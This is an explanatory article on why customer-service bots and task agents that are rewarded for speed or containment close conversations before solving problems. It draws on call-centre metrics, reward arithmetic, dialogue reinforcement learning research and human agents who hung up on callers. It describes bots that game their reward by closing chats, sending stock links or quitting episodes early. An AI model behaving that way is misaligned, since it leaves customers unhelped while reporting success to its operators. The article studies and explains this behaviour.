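# Why customer-service and task bots end interactions early when rewarded for speed

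## What support bots are scored on and how a score shapes them

A support bot is a program that answers a company's customers by chat, email or phone, and a task agent is one that carries out a job for its user, such as changing a booking. Companies judge both by scores, and a score that rewards speed can favour a bot that stops before it has solved the problem. In an ordinary case, a customer finds that a shop has charged her card twice for one order, and she opens a chat. The bot sends a link to a help page about billing, asks whether she needs anything else, and closes the chat after a minute without a reply. The company's dashboard records the case as resolved in under three minutes without a human agent, even though the second charge is still on her card.

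A bot ends early when it closes, abandons or hands off an interaction without solving a problem that more work could have solved. A bot that cannot issue refunds is right to hand off a customer who needs one to a human agent at once, because more messages would not help her. The bot in the example ended early if it could have looked up the two payments and reversed one.

### The common measures

Handle time is the time an agent, human or software, spends on one contact. Genesys, which makes call-centre software, defines *average handle time (AHT)* as the total of talk time, hold time and after-call paperwork, divided by the number of interactions. TechTarget notes that firms generally leave out hold time for chat and email. Typical values depend heavily on the kind of problem. Technical-support chats averaged about 40 minutes at the software firm studied in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson,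 Li and Raymond, 2023), while after-sales chats on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao take under eight minutes.

Resolution time runs from when a case opens to when a person or program marks it closed. It can span several contacts and days, but it can also be very short just because someone closed the case.

Containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human agent. Decagon sells support bots, and its glossary entry *Chatbot containment rate* first describes these contacts as fully resolved by the bot, but then includes any session that ends without a request for a transfer. By that definition, the customer with the double charge counts as a success. Google Cloud's *Virtual agent chat dashboard* is more precise because it separately counts chats that the customer left before the bot had finished.

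Resolution rate is the share of conversations counted as solved, so it depends on who decides what counts. A resolution is confirmed when the customer says the problem is solved or a check of records shows that it is. Several vendors also count assumed resolutions, in which the customer simply doesn't reply.

First-contact resolution is the share of problems settled in the customer's first contact. To measure it, the firm has to wait and see whether the customer comes back about the same problem, and it needs a way to recognise that the problem is the same.

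Satisfaction scores come from surveys in which customers usually give a rating from one to five. The net promoter score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. Both scores cover only the customers who answer.

| Measure | Who collects it | When the figure is available | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle time | Chat or phone software | When the contact and its paperwork end | The conversation only |
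| Resolution time | Case-tracking system | When the case closes | The case record |
| Containment rate | Bot platform | When the session ends | The conversation only |
| Resolution rate | Bot vendor or operator, by its own rule | When the session ends or times out | The problem if confirmed, the conversation if assumed |
| First-contact resolution | Operator, by matching later contacts | Days later | The problem, indirectly |
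| Satisfaction score | Survey software | After the contact, for those who answer | The customer's opinion |

These measures don't always improve together. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba gave about half of 5,940 newly hired human agents, chosen at random, an AI assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions. Over four weeks and about 2.56 million chats, access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised the average rating by 0.042 points out of five, though customers rated only about 15% of chats. The share of customers who returned with the same issue within three days, which Alibaba uses to judge whether the problem was solved, was 38% and did not change significantly. This measure is imperfect too, since customers who have given up do not return, but it is a much better sign than chat length of whether a problem such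 as a double charge was fixed.

Speed figures are also easier to get. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had handle times for every agent in their sample because the software produced them. They had resolution rates and satisfaction scores for only some agents, because the subcontractors who employed many of the agents did not collect these measures consistently.

### Why firms watch the clock

Agents' salaries make up over two-thirds of a call centre's running costs, according to *Service Times in Call Centers* by Gans, Liu and colleagues. In the paper, managers of centres with thousands of agents estimate that a one-second change in the average call can be worth millions of dollars a year. Shorter calls require fewer agents because the average number busy at any moment is the number of calls arriving per hour multiplied by the handle time in hours. A centre that takes 600 calls an hour at six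 minutes each keeps 60 agents busy. Cutting 30 seconds from each call reduces that to 55.

A call center also needs some spare agents because calls arrive in bunches. Staffing software uses queueing models to calculate how many. In Erlang-C, the older standard model, every caller waits until an agent answers. The later Erlang-A model includes callers who hang up when they run out of patience. In both models, a long call delays everyone behind it, so a short handle time reduces waiting as well as payroll costs.

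Customers like quick answers, up to a point. In the Alibaba experiment, speed and ratings improved together. But Harvard's D^3 Institute describes a study in which a human agent took over from a failed bot. When the agent replied very fast, customers suspected they were still talking to the bot, and a slower reply improved their mood.

A bot draws no salary, so the expensive event is handing the customer to a person. Intercom, a company that sells customer-service software, advertises that a conversation resolved by its bot, Fin, has "zero human handle time" and costs $0.99. Containment, the share of conversations a bot finishes without a handoff, therefore plays much the same role for bots as handle time does for human agents. Dashboards report speed for bots too. Google Cloud, for example, lists the average number of turns per session beside the escalation rate. Containment also predates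 language models. At the American bank whose records Gans and colleagues analysed, an automated voice system already completed about 80% of calls in 2001.

Many firms know that speed alone is a misleading measure, so they pair it with another. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, agents' bonuses usually depended on both chats per hour and resolution rate. Managers estimated that these bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. The pairing suits that work because the best agents often asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but kept them from fixing the wrong thing. The trade press now carries the same argument about bots. In *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution*, Knight (2026) reports that two industry analysts urged companies to rely less on containment and to ask whether the customer's need was met. They were speaking at an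 event built around interviews with software vendors, so this is stronger evidence of what the industry says it wants than of what it measures.

### How reinforcement learning turns a score into behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and scoring. The program follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action at each point. For the double charge, the actions might include asking for the order number, looking up the payments, issuing a refund, sending a help link, handing off, and taking the closing action, by which the bot itself ends the interaction. An episode is one complete run, from the customer's first message to the end. A reward function returns a number, the reward, during or after the episode, and training tries to maximize the average total reward per episode. The reward function can be simple. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business,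 offers one in which code checks whether the model's output is correct.

In rough outline, a language model trained with a reward function makes many attempts at the same task, the function scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the changes as gradual and adds that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way, because there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

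Suppose a trainer gives a support bot one point for every chat that ends within three minutes and nothing for longer chats. When a customer reports a billing error, the bot scores a point every time it sends the help link and closes the chat. If it looks up the customer's payments instead, it scores only when the lookup is quick. After enough rounds of training, the bot learns to send the link. It doesn't need a notion of haste or a rule telling it to abandon these customers. Adding points for solved problems changes the outcome only if they outweigh the points lost to slow lookups.

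This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training chat models, describes a closely related problem called over-optimisation. In that kind of training, the reward comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and its scores at best correlate with real usefulness. Training a chat model to raise those scores makes it better for a while and then worse, even as the scores keep rising. Lambert connects this to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

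A bot under pressure for speed would plausibly follow the same curve. It would first cut repeated greetings and needless questions, which helps customers. To save more time, it would probably skip the payment lookup, which is the slow part. OpenAI's guide also warns against training on tasks where a lucky guess can earn the reward. Sending a stock help link is such a guess. It takes one message and suits a fair number of billing questions, and if the reward never checks the outcome, the bot earns it whether or not the link helps.

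How much a reward for speed can lead a bot to end conversations early depends on what the trained part controls. In some products, the model that writes the answers does not decide when a conversation is over. Fin, for example, runs on nine separate models, including one that detects when a conversation has ended and another that decides whether to hand it off. A model that cannot close a conversation can still write a reply that leaves the customer with nothing useful to say back, which has the same effect on her.

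### Four routes from a score to an early ending

A score can produce the closed chat and the uncorrected charge in four ways: training (here, reinforcement learning), selection, design and counting. Each requires different evidence and a different fix.

In the training route, the score is used to train the model, which changes its behaviour. Developers already train support models on operational outcomes. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, which suggested replies to human agents, was a language model further trained on past conversations labelled for resolution and handling time. In 2026 VentureBeat reported that Intercom had trained a model called Fin Apex 1.0 with reinforcement learning based on "real resolution outcomes", and Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* says that the model now answers nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations. Resolution is a much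 better reward than speed, provided that a resolution means a solved problem. VentureBeat does not say whether the model earned the same reward when a customer went silent as when a customer said thank you. It does say that the training aimed to teach the model to tell a solved issue from a customer who is still frustrated. Fin advertises the successor model by its 8.6% gain in confirmed resolutions, which is the stricter count, but these are all a vendor's claims about its own product.

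In the selection route, the operator tries several prompts or models and keeps whichever scores best, without changing the model's training. The usual tool is the A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to different versions and compares the results. OpenAI describes Intercom comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4.1 in this way, by resolution rate and customer satisfaction. Each round resembles a step of reinforcement learning in which people make the adjustments, and enough rounds can change a bot's behaviour a lot. If one prompt tells the bot to close the conversation as soon as it has given an answer, and the operator ranks prompts by handle time, that prompt will probably win. The bot will then end conversations early even though nobody trained it to. The defence is to track more than one metric. Tabacof (2025), in *Slower Feels Smarter*, writes that Intercom runs hundreds of such tests a year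 and tracks dozens of metrics in each.

In the design route, the early ending is built into the conversation flow, so retraining the model will not remove it. A flow may show three help articles before it offers a person, hide the option to request a human agent, or close after a minute of silence. The purpose is what the industry calls deflection, which means keeping customer contacts from reaching staff. Anthropic quotes an Intercom executive who says his company never wanted to build a "deflection engine" that would frustrate customers and get in their way. He is describing competitors, so his remark is evidence that the industry recognises the design, but not strong evidence of how common it is. A company can also put a bot in front of its human agents without using this design. Taobao's customers meet a chatbot first, and it can pass them to a person in the same window when it fails.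 Some designed handoffs are sensible. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, the manual for the measures in its bot-building product Copilot Studio, gives the example of a rule that sends any transfer above $25,000 to a human.

The counting route improves the figure without any change in the bot. An operator might switch dashboards, for instance, and Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* warns that two of the company's own products calculate "resolution rate" differently. The figure can also improve under the same counting rule if customers behave differently. In late 2024, Intercom delayed Fin's replies by 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds in a small share of conversations, and Fin's resolution rate rose by up to two percentage points. Tabacof found that this was mainly because more customers left. A customer who leaves after receiving an answer,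 without complaining or asking for a person, counts as an assumed resolution.

Part of the rise may have been real. Confirmed resolutions, which require a customer to say that the answer helped, also rose, by 0.4 points at the longer delays. Tabacof's best guess is that a slower reply looks more considered. But most of the gain came from customers who had said nothing.

The routes can also affect one another. Intercom charges its clients per resolution, and a team that chose versions by the number of resolutions alone would have shipped the slower bot. A quirk of counting would then have determined a product decision. Intercom instead kept making Fin faster. It now also corrects for delay when it compares versions, if necessary by adding a third version that replies as slowly as the old one.

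## When closing at once earns the highest score

A score leads to early endings only where ending early scores better than carrying on, which can be worked out by arithmetic if the dialogue is small enough. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) proposed treating dialogue design as an optimisation problem, in which the designer assigns a penalty to everything undesirable and looks for the strategy with the lowest total. In one of their examples, that strategy can be to say goodbye before asking anything.

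### Asking for a date

A spoken system needs a day and a month. It can ask for both in one open question ("Which date?"), ask two narrow questions, or close the dialogue and submit whatever it has. In the case considered here, its speech recogniser makes more mistakes on the open question than on the narrow ones.

In the MIT lecture slides *Dialogue Systems*, Barzilay (2004) assigns a penalty of w_i to each interaction (including closing), w_e to each wrong value, and w_f to each value still missing at the end. The chance of getting a value wrong is p1 after the open question and p2 after a narrow one. The last two columns below use illustrative numbers: w_e = 4, w_f = 2, p1 = 0.3 and p2 = 0.1.

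| Strategy | Expected cost | If w_i = 1 | If w_i = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close at once | w_i + 2w_f | 5 | 7 |
| One open question, then close | 2w_i + 2·p1·w_e | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Two narrow questions, then close | 3w_i + 2·p2·w_e | 3.8 | 9.8 |

Asking twice gives the lowest total penalty when each interaction adds 1, but closing at once is better when each adds 3, even though two questions would have got the whole date right about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9, if the errors are independent). Only the penalty per interaction differs between the two columns; the caller and the recogniser are the same.

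The switch can also be abrupt. With these numbers, all three strategies have a total penalty of 5.6 when w_i is 1.6. The best system asks two questions when w_i is just below that value and none when it is just above. A better open question would make the change more gradual. If p1 were 0.2, asking one question would be best for any w_i between 0.8 and 2.4. An operator who gradually puts more weight on speed could therefore see no effect for a while and then a very large one.

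Levin and colleagues point out that closing first is optimal when recognition errors are too frequent. Closing beats two narrow questions when p2 is greater than (w_f − w_i)/w_e, which is 0.25 if w_i is 1. To be the best of the three strategies, it must also beat the open question, which here requires p1 to be above 0.375. Closing for this reason is easier to defend than closing because of a high penalty per turn. In the example, a wrong date is penalized twice as heavily as a missing one, and a system that often mishears may do harm by submitting a form.

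To find the best strategy in larger dialogues, Levin and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state and its cost depend only on the current state and the action taken. The date example has 411 states: one with nothing filled in, 12 with only a month, 31 with only a day, 366 with both, and one for the end. The lowest expected cost from a state s is

V(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

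where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Solving this for every state gives the best action in each, including the states in which the best action is to close.

They then applied the method to an air-travel information system, which learned by talking to a program that played the traveller. The objective included the length of the interaction, the number of records retrieved, the burden of presenting them, and a measure of success. By Barzilay's account, the best strategy was to greet the traveller, ask questions that narrowed the search, query the database, ask for a looser condition if nothing matched, present the result, and only then close. A time penalty makes a bot quit early only if the penalty is large compared with what the bot gains by staying.

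### The price of one more turn

The comparison works for any bot that can close a conversation. Suppose a solved conversation pays R, an unsolved one pays U, and each turn costs c. If the chance that the problem is already solved is p, closing now pays on average

p·R + (1 − p)·U

One more turn raises the chance by d. Taking that turn and then closing pays on average

(p + d)·R + (1 − p − d)·U − c

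Compared with closing at once, taking another turn changes the expected score by d·(R − U) − c, where d is the rise in the chance of solving the problem, R and U are the rewards for solved and unsolved problems, and c is the penalty per turn. It therefore raises the expected score only if d·(R − U) exceeds c. If R is 10 points higher than U and the penalty is 1 point, another turn must raise the chance of solving the problem by more than ten percentage points.

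Many useful turns add nothing by themselves. In the first section's example, where a shop charged a customer's card twice, asking for the order number and looking up the payments don't fix the problem; only the refund does. If those three turns together raise the chance of a solution from zero to 80%, the expected score rises by 8 for the solution and falls by 3 for the turns, so the bot should take them. A bot that judged each turn separately would stop before the first. Reinforcement learning can avoid this mistake because, as Barzilay notes, it passes penalties from later stages back to earlier actions.

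If a bot gets the same reward for closing a conversation whether or not it has solved the problem, then R − U is zero, and any penalty per turn, however small, makes the earliest possible close the highest-scoring one. Even a bot that could solve every problem within two turns would score higher by closing at once and solving none.

Few operators would choose such a reward deliberately, but the effect is the same if their software can't distinguish solved cases from abandoned ones. Software that misses only some unsolved cases still weakens the bot's incentive to continue. Suppose a solved case is meant to earn 10 points more than an unsolved one, but the software records 80% of unsolved closures as solved. The bot then loses only 2 points, on average, by leaving a problem unsolved. If each turn subtracts 1 point, another turn is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more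 than 50 percentage points, compared with 10 under an accurate count.

A bot can also end its part of an interaction by handing the customer to a person, which receives its own score. If a handoff scores lower than closing the chat with the problem unsolved, a bot that cannot solve the problem does better by closing the chat.

### Penalties and bonuses in dialogue research

Researchers who train dialogue systems have long combined a small penalty for each turn with a bonus for success. The penalty is meant to discourage pointless questions, which wouldn't lower a bot's score if only success counted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explicitly states the underlying assumption that a shorter dialogue is better.

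Papers differ a good deal in how heavily they weigh success against extra turns. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017), which compares learning algorithms on common tasks, awards 20 for success and subtracts the number of turns. In *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search* (2021), Eberhart and McMillan used a success bonus of 10 to train a system that helps programmers find the right function in a software library. *Dialog Action-Aware Transformer for Dialog Policy Learning* (2023) sets a much larger bonus and adds a penalty for failure. For each reward, the rule above gives the smallest improvement that justifies another turn.

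| Work | Each turn | Success | Failure | Rise in the chance of success that pays for one more turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* | −1 | +20 | 0 | 5 percentage points |
| Chen and colleagues | −0.05 | +1 | 0 | 5 percentage points |
| Eberhart and McMillan | −1 | +10 | 0 | 10 percentage points |
| *Dialog Action-Aware Transformer for Dialog Policy Learning* | −1 | +80 | −40 | 0.8 percentage points |

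The figures for Eberhart and McMillan leave out some smaller rewards and penalties, such as credit for moving the right function up the search results.

A large bonus normally prevents collapse because almost any real chance of success justifies several turns. Under the reward in the last row, a bot that fails on its first turn scores −41, while one that succeeds on its fortieth and final turn scores +40. Staying for all 40 turns is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 32.5%. The benchmark allows up to 25 turns, and under its reward a success on the last turn scores 20 − 25 = −5, which is worse than the −1 for failing on the first. Designers have to compare the bonus with the longest conversation a hard problem might need, because even a bonus that is too small for that conversation can look large next to a single turn.

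*Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives some evidence that, with a bonus for success, continuing a conversation can earn a higher reward than ending it early. Two programs, one seeking information and the other providing it, learned by talking to each other. Pairs trained with the WoLF algorithm took more turns than other pairs but earned higher rewards and succeeded more often, probably because they kept going longer before giving up. When each program was rewarded for success as seen from its own side, overall performance fell because the two did not help each other reach the shared goal.

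Even a reward that never makes a bot quit outright can lead it to give up some successes for speed. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a state tracker, the component that keeps a running estimate of what the user wants. In the harder of their two test domains, the trained tracker cut the average dialogue from 6.6 turns to 4.1, while the success rate fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. The reward weighted one turn the same as five percentage points of success, so saving 2.5 turns outweighed losing 3.1 points. The reward therefore rose from 0.415 to 0.507, though some customers would not have considered the change an improvement.

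The three-point drop in success was avoidable. When Chen and colleagues then trained the part of the system that chooses its actions, success reached 79.5% at 4.3 turns. In the easier domain, the new tracker had shortened dialogues without lowering success. Results also varied between runs by nearly as much as the gain in reward, so the drop is better read as an example of what the reward permits than as a reliable effect.

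Eberhart and McMillan found a similar pattern in a test with people, which they scored without the success bonus, counting only turns and the amount of text shown. Four professional programmers each tried six search tasks, using either the learned system or a plain one that listed six results at a time. The learned system scored better, −12.01 against −16.69, but its users completed 58% of their tasks, against 75% with the plain one. With so few conversations, one or two of them could account for the gap. Eberhart and McMillan attribute the plain system's success to brute force. It can show up to 150 functions in 25 turns, which is slow but often works.

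In both systems, only the user could end the conversation. The simulated programmer used in training was prompted to leave once it had found its target, so the systems saved turns by helping it find the target sooner. A real programmer can also leave with the wrong answer or none, and a score that counts only turns still rewards the shorter conversation.

### Why a learner may still give up

The rule identifies the best choice for a bot with a given level of skill. A bot has very little skill early in training, so closing at once can earn it a higher score then, even when the fully trained bot would score higher by staying.

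The benchmark's reward is 20 for success minus one per turn. If an untrained bot solves 2% of the problems on which it spends ten turns, those conversations score 0.4 − 10 = −9.6 on average, while closing on the first turn scores −1. A trained bot that solved 80% of the same problems in ten turns would average 16 − 10 = +6. The best policy is therefore to continue the conversation, but in the untrained bot's experience, continuing has scored much worse than closing. If it shifts towards closing before it has found enough successes, it stops having the long conversations in which it could find more.

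Rare success is a real difficulty in this field. Mathur and Singh's 2018 survey, *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents*, describes a database-search bot that almost always failed when its training began from random settings with a moderately large database. The survey also describes a 2017 remedy, which is to train the bot on recorded conversations first so that it already succeeds fairly often when reinforcement learning begins. A language model also starts this training with considerable skill, so it should be less likely to get stuck closing conversations at once.

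Hard cases cause a different problem, which longer training may not fix. The rule applies to each conversation separately, so a bot with a good average can still give up on customers with difficult problems. Suppose four more turns would raise the chance of solving an awkward billing problem by 15 percentage points. With a bonus of 20 points for success and a penalty of 1 point per turn, those turns would add an expected 3 points and lose 4, so the bot scores higher by closing. *Dialog Action-Aware Transformer for Dialog Policy Learning* uses a 120-point gap between success and failure, and with that gap the same four turns would add an expected 18 points.

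Some conversations reach a state from which they will fail whatever the bot does next, which *Rescue Conversations from Dead-ends* (2023) calls a dead end. Its method looks for the moment when no entry in the database matches the user's request, then adds a penalised example to the training data so that the bot learns to avoid the mistake that led there. A bot in a true dead end should stop or hand off at once.

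Dead ends are difficult to tell apart from hard cases. The travel system of Levin and colleagues also got empty search results, and it asked the traveller to relax a condition. An empty result was a dead end only for a system that couldn't ask this.

Discounting adds time pressure that a list of rewards and penalties doesn't show. Many training algorithms multiply a future reward by a factor, γ (gamma), for every step of delay. At the benchmark's value of 0.99, a bonus of 20 on the last of 25 turns is worth about 16 at the start, but at 0.9 it would be worth less than 2. Mathur and Singh report that English and Heeman left discounting out of their early work on this kind of training because they reasoned that an action's contribution to the result does not depend on how near the end it comes. Their reward was solution quality minus length, with a weight on each.

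Discounting can make an early close the best choice even when turns carry no penalty, if an unsolved closure still earns some reward. Suppose a solved case earns 10, an unsolved closure earns 5, and solving takes ten turns with a 90% chance of success. The expected reward for staying is 9.5 before discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this becomes 8.6 when discounted to the start, so the bot should stay. With γ at 0.9 it becomes 3.3, so the bot should close immediately and take the 5. Discounting can have the opposite effect when failure is penalized. A bot that is certain to fail would then gain by stalling, because a later penalty counts for less.

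### Agents that learned to stop

The clearest theoretical results concern agents that cannot reach any bonus. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analyses an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. The agent will take an action that is certain to end its existence at once if every reward is negative, because that stops the losses, and will avoid such actions if no reward is negative. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) makes the same point about games: with negative rewards, "the agent will try to end the episode as quickly as possible". Its experiments removed the signal that a game had ended, so dying became just another event. The curiosity-driven agents then tended to avoid death, because it sent them back to an opening they had already seen many times.

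An agent can learn to end episodes early even when no one has chosen a penalty for each turn. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes one for this problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Leaving immediately is best in the version where every reward is −1 and worst in the version where every reward is +1. The test targets a mistake that Kostrikov and colleagues reported in 2018 in software for imitation learning, which trains an agent on examples of good behaviour. Many of these programs wrongly assigned a value of zero to the end of an episode. If the rewards the program had learned for continuing were negative, zero was higher, so the agent ended early. The mistake is easy to miss because it raises performance on tasks where the aim is to finish quickly.

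The best-known story of this kind comes from an actual game. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter's translation of a Chinese press article, describes a simulated wolf that earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second. After 20,000 rounds of training, the designers found that their wolves were getting worse at hunting. A wolf had learned that it lost fewer points by running into a rock than by chasing sheep without catching them.

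Ten seconds of fruitless chasing lost the wolf as many points as hitting the boulder. But a competent wolf would still have done better by hunting, since even a 20-second chase with a 10% chance of a catch would match the boulder's score (10 × 0.1 − 2 = −1). The wolf probably settled on the small, certain loss before it had become good enough at hunting to find anything better, as happens with an untrained support bot. The account is second-hand and gives no success rates, so it can't show how often this happens.

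Among dialogue systems, a training run that Bernard, Kostric and Balog (2024) report in *IAI MovieBot 2.0* comes close to this case. They trained a film-recommendation bot on simulated customers. The bot earned 100 points if the customer accepted a recommendation. It lost 50 if the customer accepted no recommendation, 100 if it never made one, and 1,000 if an error occurred while the software was updating its record of the conversation. They compared two standard learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, and a version of DQN that also received the purpose of each side's last message.

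| Policy | Average utterances | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 3.2 | 1.9% | −180.7 |
| DQN | 33.3 | 14.4% | −286.3 |
| DQN with the last messages' purposes | 17.1 | 50.4% | −88.0 |

The A2C policy almost never succeeded, yet it earned a higher reward than the plain DQN policy, which succeeded over seven times as often. Based on the averages, Bernard and colleagues suggest that A2C may have been ending conversations in the first few utterances, before it could recommend anything.

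It is also unclear whether pressure for speed was responsible. The paper describes a reward per turn as an optional setting and does not say that these runs used one. The 1,000-point penalty is another plausible explanation. If each further exchange carried even a 1% risk of an error, it would lower the expected reward by 10 points, as much as a turn penalty of 10. The software failed to update its record correctly in 18.5% of A2C's conversations and 62.8% of plain DQN's, which fits this explanation. A heavy penalty for mistakes could likewise act as a turn penalty for a support bot, even if nobody intended to reward speed.

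Quitting also earned far less reward than the best of the three policies, a DQN with more information about the conversation. That policy needed about half as many utterances as plain DQN and satisfied half of its simulated customers.

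## Human agents who hung up to shorten their calls

Human agents also end conversations early, and the telephone records of a small Israeli bank contain a clear case. Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005) analysed every call to the bank's call centre in 1999 in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*. Of more than 1.2 million calls, about 750,000 ended in an automated voice system, and callers asked for an agent in the other 450,000. About 80% of those callers got through, and the rest gave up while waiting. The records show the type of each request and when each conversation began and ended, but not what was said.

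### Calls of under ten seconds

From January to October, 7% of conversations with an agent lasted less than ten seconds, compared with 2% in November and December. The manager had discovered that most of these short calls came from agents who hung up on customers to get extra rest, and the centre took steps in October to stop this. The centre had about 20,000 such calls in the first ten months. At the later rate it would have had about 6,000, so agents probably hung up on some 14,000 callers.

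Mandelbaum, Sakov and Zeltyn (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of a Call Center*, broke the same records down by agent and found large differences. One agent took about 6% of the served calls from January to October but accounted for nearly a quarter of the very short ones. In July, 865 of this agent's 2,416 calls ended within ten seconds, compared with four in November, after the correction. For some colleagues, the share of such short calls never exceeded 2% in any month.

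The agent who hung up most was doing well by the usual measures. This agent's calls averaged 140 seconds in July, against 182 for the whole centre, and only two of the regular agents in the report's tables took more calls that month. Without the very short calls, the agent's average was about 215 seconds, so the apparent speed came from hanging up. Ranking agents by handle time would have wrongly favoured this agent over another who handled almost nothing but stock trading and averaged 431 seconds.

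The problem was also hard to see in the centre's overall average; Mandelbaum and colleagues describe it as "well hidden within the averages" that managers use. A rise from 2% to 7% in calls of a few seconds lowers an average of 200 seconds by only about ten, and the monthly average varied between 175 and 211 seconds anyway. The centre took at least ten months to discover the hang-ups, which it did because an unusual number of customers complained. Its records could not reliably show how many customers had to ring back, because they identified the caller in only about 47% of calls.

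Brown and colleagues attribute the hang-ups at the bank to agents wanting rest. The case is therefore good evidence that agents hung up and that average call length failed to reveal it, but weak evidence that a speed target was the cause. A target for average call length would still have rewarded the same behaviour. Brown and colleagues also remark that agents elsewhere abandon customers, often because an incentive scheme puts too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls handled, but they give no figures.

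Records from a much larger American bank are similarly inconclusive. Gans and colleagues found that calls ended by the agent were shorter on average than those ended by the customer, although the norm there was to let the customer hang up first. When a call passed through several agents, the first agent's part was shorter on average, and most types of transferred call took longer to serve. Agents who rush and pass problems on would produce this pattern, but so would agents who quickly and correctly recognise that a colleague should take the call.

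Some evidence also suggests that long queues alone did not make agents cut calls short. At the American bank, conversations were longer when more callers were giving up in the queue, a sign of congestion. At the Israeli bank, they were longest at the busiest times of day.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives the standard economic explanation for this kind of neglected work. In its model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Tying pay closely to the measured tasks then draws effort away from the others. One of the paper's examples is teaching, where pay based on pupils' test scores may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

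In a simple version, a support agent divides her effort between speed, which the firm measures, and care, which it does not. Care might mean asking one more question or checking an account. Even without a bonus, she puts some effort into each, perhaps out of habit or pride. Suppose the firm then offers a bonus of b for each unit of speed. If x is the resulting change in her effort on speed and y is the change in her effort on care, the changes cost her

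½x² + ½y² + kxy

where k, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much harder effort on one task makes the other. She chooses x and y to make bx minus this cost as large as possible, which gives

x = b / (1 − k²) and y = −k·b / (1 − k²)

If k is zero, the bonus increases speed and leaves care alone. If k is positive, each extra unit of speed takes k units away from care. When a unit of speed is worth P to the firm and a unit of care is worth V, the best bonus is

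b = P − kV

"Best" here means giving the largest joint gain, which is the firm's benefit minus the agent's cost of effort. Suppose speed and care are each worth 4 per unit, k is 0.5, and the agent would put 5 units of effort into each without a bonus.

| Bonus per unit of speed | Effort on speed | Effort on care | Joint gain compared with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
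| 4 | 10.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

The best bonus is 2, half of what speed is worth to the firm. A bonus of 4, the full value of speed, would be right if speed were the agent's only task, but here it makes her so fast and careless that the firm loses the entire gain. If care were worth 8 per unit, the best bonus would be zero, and above 8 the firm would do better to pay agents for being slow.

Holmström and Milgrom's full model also includes luck. Because workers dislike pay that depends on chance, the firm should offer an even smaller bonus for speed when its measure of speed is noisier. In one version, where workers can shift effort freely between tasks and the firm needs the unmeasured task done, the best contract is a flat wage. This result depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

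A firm can also measure more of the work. If the firm in the example found a way to pay a bonus of 2 for care, the best bonus for speed would rise from 2 to 3. If it could measure both perfectly, it should pay 4 for each. This is a good reason to tie bonuses to both chats per hour and resolution rate, as the software company studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues usually did. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. The first job can then carry strong incentives without harming the other tasks.

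The model fits the Israeli bank only loosely. In the model, the agent works harder at speed and neglects care, whereas the agents who hung up did less work overall and still looked faster. This required no bonus, only a measure that counted calls the agent cut off the same as short, completed ones. Smaller bonuses would not have stopped agents who wanted a rest, but a check on very short calls would have exposed them.

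### When agents become faster without solving less

Faster service does not always mean that agents are neglecting customers. The strongest evidence for this comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who followed 5,172 agents and about 3 million chats while a company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Because agents received it at different times, they could compare each agent's change in performance with that of colleagues who did not yet have it. They also allowed for each agent's experience. Their manuscript of November 2024 gives these average effects:

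| Measure | Average before the assistant | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Handle time | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Resolution rate | 82% | +1.3 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.12 points, essentially unchanged |
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30, or 15% |

Agents resolved more problems almost entirely because they handled more chats, with about the same success rate. Shorter chats explain only part of this increase, since agents could also handle several at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the same 15% in the version published in 2025. The often-quoted 14% comes from an earlier draft, which estimated 13.8%. That estimate appears in *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI*, a summary by NBER, the American economics research organisation that circulated the draft.

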